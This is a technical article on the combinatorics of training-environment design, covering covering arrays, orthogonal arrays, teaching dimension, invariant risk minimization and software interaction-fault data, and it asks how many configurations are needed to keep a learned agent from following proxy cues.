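Connecting all the points takes far fewer lines than drawing every possible line, so this condition can require far fewer rows than strength 2d. Damaschke proved that a number of queries of order d·2ᵈ log n + d²·2ᵈ is enough, and Bshouty and Costa reduced this to order d·2ᵈ log n. Their proof gives an explicit bound of 2d·2ᵈ⁺¹·ln(2n) queries. For 100 inputs and d = 10, that is about 217,000, while an array of strength 20 needs at least 2²⁰ rows, which is more than a million. The bound is loose for small problems. With ten inputs and d = 2, it gives 96 queries, although a 24-row array of strength 4 is enough.

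Learners can also choose each query based on earlier answers. In Damaschke's method, the learner starts with a covering array of strength d and then makes on the order of d log n more queries. Bshouty and Costa also give a randomized method that needs on the order of d log n + 2ᵈ log(1/δ) queries, where δ ≤ 1/d is the permitted probability of error. The factor 2ᵈ no longer multiplies log n. By analogy, a designer could train on a short array, test which rules the agent might be following, and add configurations that separate those rules. The analogy is imperfect because a membership query returns the value of the hidden function, while a test of an agent shows only what the agent does in that configuration.

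### Teaching one known objective

A designer who can reward the intended behaviour already knows the target, so the task is closer to teaching than to querying. *On the Complexity of Teaching* (Goldman and Kearns, 1992) defines a teaching sequence as a set of labelled examples that the target fits and no other rule in a given class does. Each target in the class has a shortest teaching sequence, and the teaching dimension is the length of the longest of these. The definition assumes only that the learner ends with a rule that fits all the examples, so it doesn't matter how the learner chooses among the rules that fit.

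Goldman and Kearns prove that finding the shortest teaching sequence is equivalent to the minimum set cover problem. Each rival rule is an object to cover, and each possible example covers the rivals it contradicts. In the two-box task, a configuration with the star on A and all nine cues on B covers nine rivals, including "choose the red box". Finding the shortest sequence is computationally hard in general, but a greedy method that always picks the example contradicting the most remaining rivals comes within a logarithmic factor of the shortest. A designer who has an explicit list of proxies can use this method without a covering array.

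The number of examples depends heavily on which rivals the class contains. One of their theorems concerns conjunctions, meaning rules of the form "choose B only if these factors have these values". With n two-valued factors, a target that uses r of them needs min(r + 2, n + 1) examples. "Choose B only if the star is on B" has r = 1, so three configurations are enough for any number of cues:

- the star on B and every cue on A
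- the star on B and every cue on B
- the star on A and every cue on A.

The two configurations with the star on B show that no cue matters to the conjunction, and the third shows that the star does matter. But these three configurations are still consistent with some more complicated rules, such as "choose the starred box, unless the other box is red but smaller".

At the other extreme, Goldman and Kearns describe a class in which each rival differs from the target on just one example, and no two rivals share that example. Each example then rules out only one rival, so the teacher needs as many examples as there are rivals. Ruling out every possible proxy in the two-box task takes all 1,024 configurations for the same reason. Covering arrays are useful for classes between these extremes, where rules use only a few factors but may combine them in any way.

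### Log N experiments in causal discovery

Causal discovery allows a similar saving. The aim is to find which of N variables directly influence which others by randomizing some variables and observing the rest. Randomizing only one variable per experiment takes N − 1 experiments in the worst case. Eberhardt, Glymour and Scheines (2012) proved in *On the Number of Experiments Sufficient and in the Worst Case Necessary* that if each experiment can randomize any number of variables independently, about log₂ N + 1 experiments are sufficient, and in the worst case necessary. With 1,000 variables, this reduces the worst case from 999 experiments to 10.

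Randomizing exactly one of two variables reveals the direction of influence between them, but randomizing both gives no information about that pair. The method therefore randomizes half the variables, then half of each resulting group, and so on, until every pair has had at least one experiment in which only one of its variables was randomized. An experiment with no randomization may also be needed to show which pairs are linked.

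The plan can be written as a table with a row for each experiment and a column for each variable, where each entry is "randomized" or "not randomized". Every two columns must differ in some row. Strength 2 is stricter because it requires all four combinations for each pair of columns. The comparison with training environments is also limited because each experiment is not a single configuration. Eberhardt and colleagues assume that each experiment reveals the true statistical independence relations, which in practice takes many observations. They also assume that no unmeasured variable influences several of the measured ones, that data selection introduces no bias, and that there are no feedback loops. Their result gives no reason to expect that ten environments are enough for a trained agent.

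### When the assumptions fail

The guarantee covers only proxies that use factors listed in the table. If a shadow always falls beside the starred box and shadows are not in the table, an array of any strength can fail to rule out the proxy "choose the box with the shadow."

The discrete values must also capture every detail that affects a rule's choice. A generator can create many levels from one configuration, and the proof assumes each rule makes the same choice in all of them. Suppose one factor records which box is nearer, and the proxy is "choose the nearer box if it is within two metres, and otherwise choose the starred box". If the generator always puts the nearer box three metres away, this proxy follows the star in every level, even though the table contains every combination of "nearer" and "star".

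Finer values reduce the problem, but ten steps each for distance and size require at least 100 rows. A teaching sequence can be much shorter if every candidate rule has the form "distance between these limits and size between those". Goldman and Kearns show that 2 + 2d examples are enough to teach such a rule with d factors, however many steps each factor has. Distance and size therefore need six examples: two at opposite corners of the permitted region and four just outside its edges. The designer has to know the form of the rules and place the examples at the edges, which a covering array doesn't do.

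Limiting the number of factors a rule can use is an assumption about the learner. An array with 24 rows leaves 1,000 of the 1,024 configurations unseen, so 2¹⁰⁰⁰ different rules make the correct choice in every row. If the array has strength 4, the intended rule is the only one of these that uses just the star and at most three cues. A network that memorizes the rows may compute any of the others.

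Finally, the guarantee removes a proxy only if the learner rejects a rule after a single contradiction. Training by gradient descent instead adjusts a network's parameters repeatedly to reduce its average error. If training samples the N rows equally often and the proxy fails in m of them, an agent that follows the proxy receives an average reward of 1 − m/N. In the six-row array, a single-cue proxy fails in at least two rows, so it gets at most 0.67. In a 24-row array of strength 4, the proxy that ignores the star only when the other box is red, larger and nearer may fail in just two rows, one for each position of the star, and so average 0.92. Proxies that fail only in rare cases therefore need a high-strength array to expose them and also reduce an agent's reward the least.

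Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that a different training objective avoids this dilution. Instead of maximizing average reward, training can minimize the agent's regret on whichever distribution of levels is worst for it, where regret is the difference between the best achievable reward and the reward the agent gets. Any policy within ε of the best possible result on this objective is also within ε of the maximum reward on every distribution of those levels. If the levels are the rows of a covering array, a proxy that fails a single row has a worst-case regret of 1, however many rows there are. The theorem applies only if training gets close to that optimum, which practical methods don't always do.

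With ordinary training, a network can learn a proxy even when the data contain many counterexamples. LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, analyse a two-layer network whose inputs are lists of d values, each 1 or −1. The correct label is the exclusive-or of two of the values, and a third value, the shortcut, agrees with the label in most examples. They assume that the share of counterexamples shrinks faster than 1/log d as d grows. After roughly as much training as the network would need to learn the exclusive-or without the shortcut, its accuracy on counterexamples tends to zero. The theorem uses large batches, which can still contain many counterexamples and every combination of the three values that matter. With s = 2 and p = 1, such data separate the rules, but the network still learns the shortcut.

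This happens because the shortcut grows exponentially fast early in training and soon gives confident, correct answers on most examples. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) describes the same process for discriminative classifiers, which learn to predict the label directly from the input. Once the shortcut fits the majority, the loss on those examples flattens and provides little gradient for learning anything else, and the model then overfits to the few remaining examples. In the two-box task, the agent would follow the red paint and memorize the rows where doing so fails.

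A proxy that persists early on may lose its influence later. If the share of counterexamples stays constant as d grows, LaBonte and Muthukumar find preliminary evidence that the network eventually learns the exclusive-or, though it does not forget the shortcut. In *Complexity Matters*, Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024) trained small networks on a constant supply of new examples in which an intended and a spurious Boolean function usually agreed. Even at a correlation setting of 0.99, which makes one example in a hundred a counterexample, the network eventually fitted the intended function perfectly. Learning took longer when the spurious function was simpler. Stronger correlations had little effect up to a certain strength, beyond which training time rose sharply.

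## What does it take to remove the correlation itself?

A covering array makes each proxy of limited size fail in at least one row, but the proxy may be right in most of the others. To remove the correlation, the table must make the proxy fail as often as it succeeds. This takes more rows. For ten two-valued factors, a table in which no two factors are correlated needs 12 rows, while a pairwise covering array needs 6. For 100 factors, the numbers are more than 100 and 10.

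### The correlations in the six-row array

In the six-row array for the two-box task, the star and the red paint are on the same box in rows 1, 2, 3 and 6 and on different boxes in rows 4 and 5. "Choose the red box" therefore earns the reward in four of the six rows, and the correlation is 2 × 4/6 − 1 = 1/3. The factor F10 matches the star only in rows 1 and 4, so following it earns the reward in two of the six rows, a correlation of −1/3. Every pair of columns has one of these two correlations, because the columns both contain a 1 in either two rows, which gives four matching rows, or one row, which gives two.

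A negative correlation helps a learner as much as a positive one, because the learner can choose the box that the cue does not point to. With F10, this rule is right in four rows. Six of the nine cues have a correlation of 1/3 with the star, and the other three (F6, F9 and F10) have one of −1/3. Following any one of the six, or going against any one of the three, earns 0.67 on average.

An agent can combine these weak correlations. In every row, exactly six of the nine rules are right, so an agent that takes a majority vote among them earns full reward in all six rows without using the star. The guarantee for strength 2 doesn't exclude this proxy, because the proxy uses nine cues rather than one. It is still a very simple rule, since a single artificial neuron can compute a weighted vote.

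A cleverer choice of six rows would not help. If every column of a table is half 0s and half 1s, the average squared correlation between its columns is at least

(k − N + 1) / ((N − 1)(k − 1)),

a form of what coding theorists call the Welch bound. For ten factors in six rows this is 1/9, so some pair must have a correlation of at least 1/3 in size. For 100 factors in ten rows, the typical correlation is at least 0.32.

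### Orthogonal arrays and Rao's bound

An orthogonal array of strength t contains every combination of values of any t factors equally often. At strength 2 with two values per factor, each of the four combinations fills a quarter of the rows, so the number of rows must be a multiple of four. Any two factors then have the same value in half the rows, and their correlation is zero.

The following table is an orthogonal array for the two-box task:

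| Row | Star | Red | Larger | Nearer | F5 | F6 | F7 | F8 | F9 | F10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 6 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
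| 8 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 9 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 10 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 11 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 12 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

It consists of ten of the eleven columns of a design that the statisticians Robin Plackett and Peter Burman published in 1946. According to *What Can You Find Out from 12 Experimental Runs?* (Box and Bisgaard, 1992), Plackett and Burman developed such designs during the Second World War, when work on an anti-aircraft proximity fuse required studying many variables at once.

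The design also has a property that its definition doesn't promise. Box and Bisgaard report that each of the 165 ways to choose three of its eleven columns shows all eight combinations of values, four of them once and four of them twice. A counting argument shows why none can be missing:

1. Each pair of values in two columns appears in three rows, which divides the table into four groups of three.
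2. If some combination with a third column were missing, balance would force the third column to be constant within each group.
3. Suppose a fourth column has p ones in one group. To be balanced against the other three columns, it must have 3 − p ones in each of the remaining groups.
4. It then has p + 3(3 − p) = 9 − 2p ones in total. This has to be six, so p would have to be 1.5, which is impossible.

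Xu, Phoa and Wong (2008) give Cheng's general theorem in *Recent Developments in Nonregular Fractional Factorial Designs*. A two-valued orthogonal array of strength 2 with at least four columns covers every three-factor combination if its number of rows is not a multiple of eight.

Twelve rows is also the minimum for covering every three-factor combination of ten factors. A designer who needs strength 3 in the two-box task can therefore have zero correlation between all pairs without adding rows.

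This coincidence doesn't last as the number of factors grows. Rao's bound, which Xu and colleagues state as N − 1 ≥ k(v − 1) for N rows and k factors with v values each, requires at least k + 1 rows for two-valued factors at strength 2. If the two values are written as −1 and 1, each column is a vector of N numbers. Two columns with zero correlation are perpendicular, and each is also perpendicular to the column of all ones because it contains −1 and 1 equally often. The k factor columns and the column of ones are therefore k + 1 mutually perpendicular vectors. An N-dimensional space can contain at most N of these, so k + 1 can't exceed N.

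The next table rounds Rao's bound up to a multiple of four.

| Two-valued factors | Fewest rows that cover all pairs | Rows needed for zero correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 | 12 |
| 20 | 8 | at least 24 |
| 100 | 10 | at least 104 |
| 1,000 | 14 | at least 1,004 |

The extra rows of an orthogonal array ensure that no weighted vote of the cues can earn full reward, however many cues there are. If we multiply the vote's score in each row by the star's value (−1 or 1) and add up the results, the total is zero, because the star's column is perpendicular to every cue's column. If the vote were right in every row, every product would be positive and the total could not be zero. But this only guarantees that the vote fails in at least one row. With nine cues in 12 rows, well-chosen weights still make it right in ten of them.

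A designer who knows that the star matters, and can move it independently, can do better with the same 12 rows. The designer takes the nine cue columns of the six-row array and uses each row twice, once with the star on each box. Every rule that ignores the star is then right in exactly one row of each pair, whether it uses one cue or a vote of all nine. The cues remain correlated with one another, but none is correlated with the star. Rao's bound is a lower bound on the number of rows needed to remove the correlation between every pair of factors, which is necessary only if the designer doesn't know which factor defines the objective or can't set it separately.

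### Aliasing, or what stays confounded

Statisticians developed orthogonal arrays to find out which factors affect a result, such as the strength of a metal part. A factor's main effect is the average change in the result when the factor changes value. An interaction is how much one factor's effect depends on another's value. Two effects are aliased if their columns are correlated in the chosen rows, so that the data can't fully separate them.

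The four-row table in the previous section, where the star is always the exclusive-or of red and larger, is itself an orthogonal array. Each cue has zero correlation with the star, yet the two together predict it perfectly, so the star's main effect is fully aliased with the interaction of the cues. This is a "regular" design, and Xu and colleagues explain that any two effects in such a design are either uncorrelated or completely indistinguishable. The number of rows in a regular two-valued design is always a power of two. The 16-row and 32-row Plackett-Burman designs are regular and miss some three-factor combinations as a result, so choosing 16 rows instead of 12 can leave more combinations missing.

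The 12-row design removes the correlation from single cues but not from pairs of cues. Its aliasing is partial, meaning that the interaction of any two factors has zero correlation with those two factors and a correlation of 1/3 or −1/3 with each of the others. *MOODE* (2024), which describes a software package for designing experiments, points out that every two-factor interaction therefore biases the estimates of the main effects it doesn't involve. The nine cues in the two-box task form 36 pairs. For example, the rule "choose A if the same box is both red and larger, and otherwise choose B" is right in eight of the 12 rows, so it earns 0.67 on average, the same as "choose the red box" earned in the six-row array.

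Xu and colleagues discuss an experiment that shows how this can mislead an analyst. In 1982, Hunter, Hodi and Eager used a 12-row Plackett-Burman design to study how seven factors, labelled A to G, affect the fatigue life of castings repaired by welding. They concluded that F and D mattered, although the effect of D had the opposite sign from earlier work. Ten years later, Hamada and Wu reanalysed the data and found that the important effects were F and the interaction of F and G. The apparent effect of D was D's own effect plus a third of that interaction. Replacing D with the interaction in the model raised the share of variation explained from 59% to 89%.

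Hamada and Wu's method assumes that few effects matter and that an interaction matters only if at least one of its factors matters on its own. The first assumption resembles the covering-array assumption that proxies use few factors. The second need not hold for a trained network, because the exclusive-or proxy, for example, uses two cues that are each useless alone.

A designer can remove the correlation from every pair of cues by adding the mirror image of each of the 12 rows, with A and B exchanged. Two cues that point to the same box in a row also do so in its mirror image, so the exclusive-or rule makes the same choice in both rows. The star moves to the other box, so the rule is right in exactly one of the two. The resulting 24 rows form an orthogonal array of strength 3. No such array for ten factors has fewer rows, because the rows with the star on A and the rows with the star on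 B must each form an orthogonal array of strength 2 for the other nine factors, which requires at least 12 rows.

Larger combinations of features can still be correlated with the star. For example, a majority vote of red, larger and nearer picks the side with the star in seven of the 12 rows. In the mirror images, the vote and the star both switch sides, so the vote is right in seven of those rows too, or 14 of the 24 in total.

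### Correlations that are merely small

Exact balance may be more than a designer needs. If a program sets every factor at random and independently, the correlation between two factors in N rows typically differs from zero by about 1/√N. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result on averages of random quantities, puts the chance that it exceeds ε in size at no more than 2e^(−Nε²/2). There are k(k − 1)/2 pairs of factors, so the expected number of pairs above ε is less than 1 once

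N > (2/ε²) · ln(k(k − 1)),

which is roughly (2/ε²) · ln(k²). For ten factors and ε = 0.1, this gives 900 rows. As with the random-row bound for coverage, the calculation shows that a suitable table exists. A single random draw of 900 rows would leave at least one pair above 0.1 about one time in ten, and about 1,500 rows are enough to guarantee a 95% chance of success.

Random rows are a poor choice for so few factors, since all 1,024 configurations together have no correlations and the orthogonal array needs only 12. They are more useful when there are many factors and the tolerance is loose. For 1,000 factors and ε = 1/3, the formula gives 249 rows, while exact balance needs at least 1,004. The number of rows grows only logarithmically with the number of factors, as it does for coverage, but halving ε quadruples it.

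Small correlations between pairs do not rule out large ones between the star and a combination of cues. Joseph Naor and Moni Naor addressed this in 1990 with small-bias sample spaces, which are lists of rows where the exclusive-or of any set of columns is 1 in almost exactly half the rows. They showed how to construct such lists explicitly. The bias is the difference between the share of rows where the exclusive-or is 1 and the share where it is 0. If only sets of up to t columns matter, the number of rows is polynomial in t, log k and 1/ε.

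Random rows have this property too. Ten factors give 175 sets of one, two or three columns, and about 1,170 random rows are enough that some table keeps every bias below 0.1. That is only 30% more rows than for pairs alone.

Near-independence also implies coverage. Within any t two-valued columns, the share of rows containing a given combination is at least (1 − (2ᵗ − 1)ε)/2ᵗ. If ε is less than 1/(2ᵗ − 1), this share is above zero, so every combination must appear. Coverage does not imply near-independence, as the majority vote in the six-row array shows.

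### Balanced covering arrays and reweighting

Balanced covering arrays fall between coverage and exact balance because they set a minimum and a maximum for how often each combination appears. Hiess and Kampel define them with separate limits for single values, pairs and so on, up to the strength of the array. In the six-row array, every single value appears exactly three times and every pair of values once or twice. If each factor has equally many 0s and 1s, a pair of values that appears n times in N rows corresponds to a correlation of 4n/N − 1 or its negative, so limiting the counts also limits the correlation. In such an array with 24 rows, if every pair of values appears between five and seven times, no correlation exceeds 1/6 in absolute value. Hiess and Kampel used these arrays to find covering array numbers, and applying them to proxy correlations goes beyond that purpose.

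High strength can force a covering array to be balanced, even though the definition requires only coverage. In a strength-4 array for ten two-valued factors, the rows that contain a given pair of values must form a strength-2 array for the other eight factors, which takes at least six rows. The shortest strength-4 array has 24 rows, so each of the four pairs of values for any two factors must appear exactly six times. Every 24-row array of this kind is therefore free of pairwise correlation. Raising the index has a similar effect. Calbert and Dougherty note that an array of index λ that reaches the minimum of λ · vᵗ rows is an orthogonal array.

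A designer can also keep the rows and change how often training uses each one. Suppose the star is on the red box in 99 of 100 configurations. If training draws the remaining configuration half the time, "choose the red box" earns only 0.5. But half of all training then happens in one configuration, which a network may memorize.

No weighting of the rows can remove the correlation from the six-row array. In each row, six of the nine single-cue rules are right, so the nine rules' average reward is two thirds however often each row appears, and at least one rule must earn two thirds or more. Gordan's theorem, a classical result on linear inequalities, implies that some set of weights makes the star uncorrelated with all the cues exactly when no weighted vote of the cues is right in every row. Short tables with many factors usually fail this condition, and the only remedy is to add rows.

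### When random rows are enough

Plain randomization is enough if configurations are easy to generate and the generator sets the factors independently. With 10,000 such levels, typical correlations between factors fall to about 0.01. Domain randomization, which varies a simulator's settings at random during training, relies on this effect. If the generator ties the proxy to the reward, however, making more levels only reproduces the correlation more precisely.

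A designed array is worth the effort if each configuration takes a lot of work to produce, for instance because people have to build the environment or write the examples by hand. With 18 two-valued factors at strength 4, the shortest array has less than a quarter as many rows as the random-row bound. But the reduction doesn't grow steadily with strength, and it almost disappeared in the large strength-6 example from Sarkar and Colbourn.

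Constraints are another reason to design the training environments. If the star can never be on A while the red paint is on B, a generator that discards such configurations leaves three equally common combinations, and "choose the red box" is right two thirds of the time. Showing the combination with the star on B and the red paint on A in half of all training would lower this to one half. But the correlation can't reach zero while all three allowed combinations appear. The covariance is the product of the shares of the two matching combinations minus the product of the shares of the two others, and the second product is always zero because one of those combinations never occurs.

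### How many environments does invariant learning need?

Theorists have separately studied how many environments a learner needs before it stops relying on spurious features. In this literature, an environment, or domain, is a whole distribution of examples, such as the patient records of one hospital. Spurious features relate to the label differently in each environment, and the learner knows which environment each example came from.

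*Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019) proposed a widely studied method, IRM, which tries to learn a representation of the data on which the same classifier is optimal in every training environment. In the two-box task, one environment might put the star on the red box 90% of the time and another 70%. The best classifier based on colour would be more confident in the first environment than in the second, but the best one based on the star would be the same in both.

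*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) analysed when this works. In its model, the label y is 1 or −1. The invariant features are normally distributed with mean y · μ_c in every environment. The d_e spurious features are normally distributed with mean y · μ_e, and μ_e varies between environments. The learner observes a fixed mixture of these features and has unlimited examples from each environment. If the mixture and the representation are linear and there are more than d_e environments, the optimal IRM solution uses only the invariant features, apart from degenerate cases. If there are d_e environments or fewer and their means μ_e are linearly independent, it relies on spurious features.

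A combination of spurious features can pass as invariant if its relation to the label, measured by the optimal coefficient, is the same in all E environments. This requirement gives E linear equations in d_e unknown weights, which have a solution as long as E is no greater than d_e. The combination carries information about the label in training, so using it lowers the training error. With one invariant and nine spurious dimensions, ruling out such combinations takes ten environments. The earlier condition from *Invariant Risk Minimization*, as Rosenfeld and colleagues summarize it, would require about 19.

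If the mixture is not linear, even this threshold no longer applies. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that nearly satisfies the practical version of IRM and matches the ideal predictor on all but an exponentially small share of the training data. In new environments far enough from the training ones, it behaves like an ordinary classifier that uses the spurious features. To prevent this, the training environments would have to approximately cover the space of possible environments, and then ordinary training could be expected to do just as well. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) gives a simple setting in which IRM selects an invariant predictor that generalizes worse than another one. *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation* (2025) shows that the practical version can produce a predictor that uses spurious features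 when the training environments are very similar.

Other learners need far fewer environments. *Iterative Feature Matching* (Chen, Rosenfeld and colleagues, 2021) keeps most of the model but assumes that the covariance matrix of the spurious features has a random component in each environment. Its algorithm divides the environments into small groups and uses a new group in each round, keeping only the combinations of features whose covariances, given the label, match across the environments in that group. Each round removes a constant fraction of the dimensions, so the number of environments needed grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of spurious dimensions. The algorithm must be given the number of invariant dimensions.

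Chen and colleagues also prove that IRM and ordinary training can still fail in this model if the environments don't outnumber the spurious dimensions. The environments are the same, so the difference between linear and logarithmic growth comes from the learning algorithm.

More recent work focuses less on the number of environments and more on how much they differ. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a parameter γ to measure how strongly the environments differ in their spurious features. In the paper's linear model, a sufficient condition for identifying the invariant features again requires one more environment than there are spurious dimensions. If the environments do not differ at all, no amount of data is enough. If they differ in every spurious direction, the number of examples needed is proportional to 1/γ², so doubling γ cuts it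 to a quarter.

In experiments on synthetic data, Zhou and colleagues normally used four environments for 16 spurious dimensions, far fewer than the 17 in the sufficient condition. Raising γ from 0.1 to 0.6 increased the share of invariant features that the method identified from 20% to 100%. In a separate comparison, using ten times as many examples increased that share from 70% to 100%. They also prove that efficient learning can be impossible with as few as two environments, even when the data contain enough information. The proof assumes that a related computational problem is hard.

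In *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?*, Dwork, Hu and Shao (2025) assume only that some rule in the learner's class does reasonably well in every domain, and that training domains are drawn at random from a fixed distribution. They make no assumption about how spurious features arise. Up to logarithmic factors, what they call the domain shattering dimension determines how many training domains are needed. This dimension is the size of the largest set of domains for which the class contains a rule for every possible pattern of success and failure. It is 1 if all domains are similar in an appropriate sense.

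Their learner minimizes its error in the worst training domain, because minimizing the average can fail. A rule with no error in half the domains and 50% error in the rest has a lower average error than a rule with 30% error everywhere. The guarantee covers only new domains from the same distribution. If that distribution always puts the star on the red box, the rule "choose the red box" satisfies the guarantee, so the theorem doesn't protect against a proxy correlation that the generator creates.

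Most of this theory also assumes many examples from each environment. *How Many Samples Are Enough for Learning Across Domains?* (2026) drops that assumption and finds that each domain needs fewer examples as the number of domains grows, down to a fixed minimum.

These environment counts and the number of rows in a covering array aren't interchangeable. A covering array guarantees only separation, and only for factors that the designer has named and can set. The environment counts describe when a particular learner can find the invariant features in a mixture, using data whose correlations nobody controls. The logarithm in the row count comes from the need to give every factor a different column, while the one in the environment counts comes from an algorithm that discards a fraction of the dimensions in each round.

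In the model of Rosenfeld and colleagues, a designer who could remove the correlation by setting the spurious means to zero would need only one environment. The spurious features would carry no information about the label, so the best classifier from ordinary training would not use them.

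## How many factors does a failure involve, in software and in trained models?

A covering array of strength t includes every combination of values for any t factors but may miss combinations involving more factors, so a designer has to choose how large t should be. Software testers base this choice on records of past failures. In the best-known studies, most failures depended on one or two factors and none on more than six. Nobody appears to have collected comparable figures for the proxies that trained models learn, so a designer of training environments can use the software figures only by analogy.

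### Counting the factors behind a software failure

The order of an interaction fault is the number of factors that must take particular values together for the software to fail. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004), in *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, give the example of a microwave oven whose controller fails when the power is high and the time is 20 minutes. This fault has order 2, so any set of tests that covers every pair of settings will trigger it.

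Their own data came from 329 error reports from the development and integration testing of a large distributed system that NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center was building to collect, analyse and store scientific data. Of the failures, 68% needed only one condition to trigger them, 93% needed two or fewer, 98% needed three or fewer, and none needed more than four.

The same paper compares these figures with a review by Wallace and Kuhn of 15 years of medical-device recalls in the United States. Of 342 recalls of software-controlled devices, only 109 had enough information to count the conditions. Testing every pair of settings would have detected 97% of those 109 faults. *Combinatorial Software Testing* (Kuhn, Kacker and colleagues, 2009) describes the one fault that needed four conditions. It appeared only when the device had administered a demand dose, 31 days had elapsed, the pump time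 was unchanged and the battery was charged.

Kuhn and Reilly (2002) did the same for two open-source programs, the Mozilla web browser and the Apache web server, in *An Investigation of the Applicability of Design of Experiments to Software Testing*. They read 171 bug reports for the server and all 194 for the browser that were marked verified, fixed and critical. In one browser bug, a window stayed blank until the user entered a search term. They counted one condition for this bug, opening the window.

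*Practical Combinatorial Testing* (Kuhn, Kacker and Lei, 2010) lists these results with two others. Each table entry is the percentage of failures that involve at most the given number of factors.

| Software | 1 factor | 2 factors | 3 factors | 4 factors | 5 factors | 6 factors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical devices | 66 | 97 | 99 | 100 | | |
| Browser | 29 | 76 | 95 | 97 | 99 | 100 |
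| Web server | 42 | 70 | 89 | 96 | 96 | 100 |
| NASA database | 68 | 93 | 98 | 100 | | |
| Network security | 17 | 62 | 87 | 98 | 100 | |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | not reported | 53 | 74 | 89 | 100 | |

Researchers planted the errors in the collision-avoidance software, whereas the other failures occurred naturally. Strength 2 accounts for 53% to 97% of failures, depending on the system, and strength 4 accounts for 89% to 100%. The guide therefore warns that pairwise testing may miss 10% to 40% of bugs or more. Denial-of-service vulnerabilities, which let an attacker make a system unavailable, involved fewer factors in a separate count. Of the 3,045 counted, 93% involved a single factor and none involved more than three.

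The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), where Kuhn works, calls this pattern the "interaction rule". NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* recommends covering all combinations of four to six factors for very strong assurance, but says this does not guarantee finding every defect.

One possible explanation is that programmers rarely write conditions with many variables. The 2010 guide by Kuhn and colleagues counts the variables in 7,685 "if" and "while" conditions from aircraft software. About 74% of the conditions contain one variable, 94% at most two and 98% at most three, although one contains 19. Most of the failure data show more factors than this. Nesting may partly explain the difference, because a fault can sit behind several conditions at once. In an example from the guide, the faulty code runs only if pressure is below 10 and, inside that branch,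 volume is above 300.

The guide also suggests that testing and use remove the simplest faults first and leave those that need more factors. The evidence is mixed. The network-security failures, which came from products already in use, involved more factors than the NASA failures, which came from development. But the medical devices were also in use, and nearly all their failures involved at most two factors.

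### What the bug reports leave out

A database of bug reports contains only the faults that somebody triggered, and high-order faults are harder to trigger. If every factor has ten values and users reach configurations at random, a fault of order 2 appears in one configuration out of 100, and a fault of order 6 in one out of a million. Kuhn and Reilly acknowledge that developers may have been finding the easier bugs. The absence of seventh-order faults from the reports is therefore weaker evidence that none exist than it might seem.

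The figure of six also rests on very few cases. In the 2002 data, 0.6% of the browser bugs and 3.6% of the server bugs needed six conditions, or about one browser report and at most six server reports. These reports may overstate the number of conditions, since people who reported server failures often listed all their configuration settings, including some that may have been irrelevant. Reports may also understate the number, since someone might name one function as the trigger when that function sets several conditions.

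More than two thirds of the medical device recalls were excluded because they lacked detail. If complicated failures are harder to describe, the remaining 109 recalls would understate how many factors the failures involved.

Failures that involve few factors are easier to find only if the tester has listed the right factors. Kuhn and Reilly found that almost every condition in the browser reports appeared in only one report, whereas server conditions often recurred. A tester who listed factors from past browser bugs would probably have missed many of the conditions behind the next ones. A designer of training environments has the same problem with cues that nobody has thought of.

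The method itself has two further limits. Most software inputs can take a huge number of values, so testers divide the values into classes and assume that the program treats all values in a class alike. The 2002 and 2004 papers also warn that covering combinations may work poorly for software whose failures depend on the order of events. The 2004 paper gives the example of the Mars Pathfinder spacecraft, where a complex series of events deadlocked critical processes. This matters for reinforcement learning because a table of factors usually describes how an episode starts, while the agent's behaviour also depends on what happens afterwards.

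### Planted faults in train-control software

*An Evaluation of Monte Carlo-Based Hyper-Heuristic for Interaction Testing* (Ahmed, Enoiu and colleagues, 2020) avoided the problem of unreported faults by planting faults in 37 programs from a train control system made by Bombardier Transportation. The programs had an average of ten input parameters each. Each of the 1,368 faulty versions contained one small change, such as a different logical operator, a negated signal or an altered constant. A test suite detected a fault if some test made the faulty version produce a different output from the original.

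| Strength | Average number of tests | Faults detected | Branches of the code covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20 | 52% | 84% |
| 3 | 51 | 57% | 87% |
| 4 | 106 | 61% | 88% |

Ahmed and colleagues had expected covering arrays of strength above 2 to detect more than 90% of faults. They suggest that faults may involve more factors than earlier studies implied.

But their results don't establish this. A suite of strength 4 contains every combination of the chosen values for any four inputs. A fault that it misses might need five or more factors, a value that the testers never chose, or an input that changes at a particular moment. Some of the planted changes may never affect an output. Timing is a strong candidate because the programs contain timers, and Ahmed and colleagues point out that these systems depend on receiving the right values at the right times.

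The gain from higher strength is also uncertain. Detection rates for individual programs ranged from 0% to 100%, and the differences between strengths were not statistically significant. But the significance test treated the three suites for each program as if they came from unrelated programs, which makes a real difference harder to detect.

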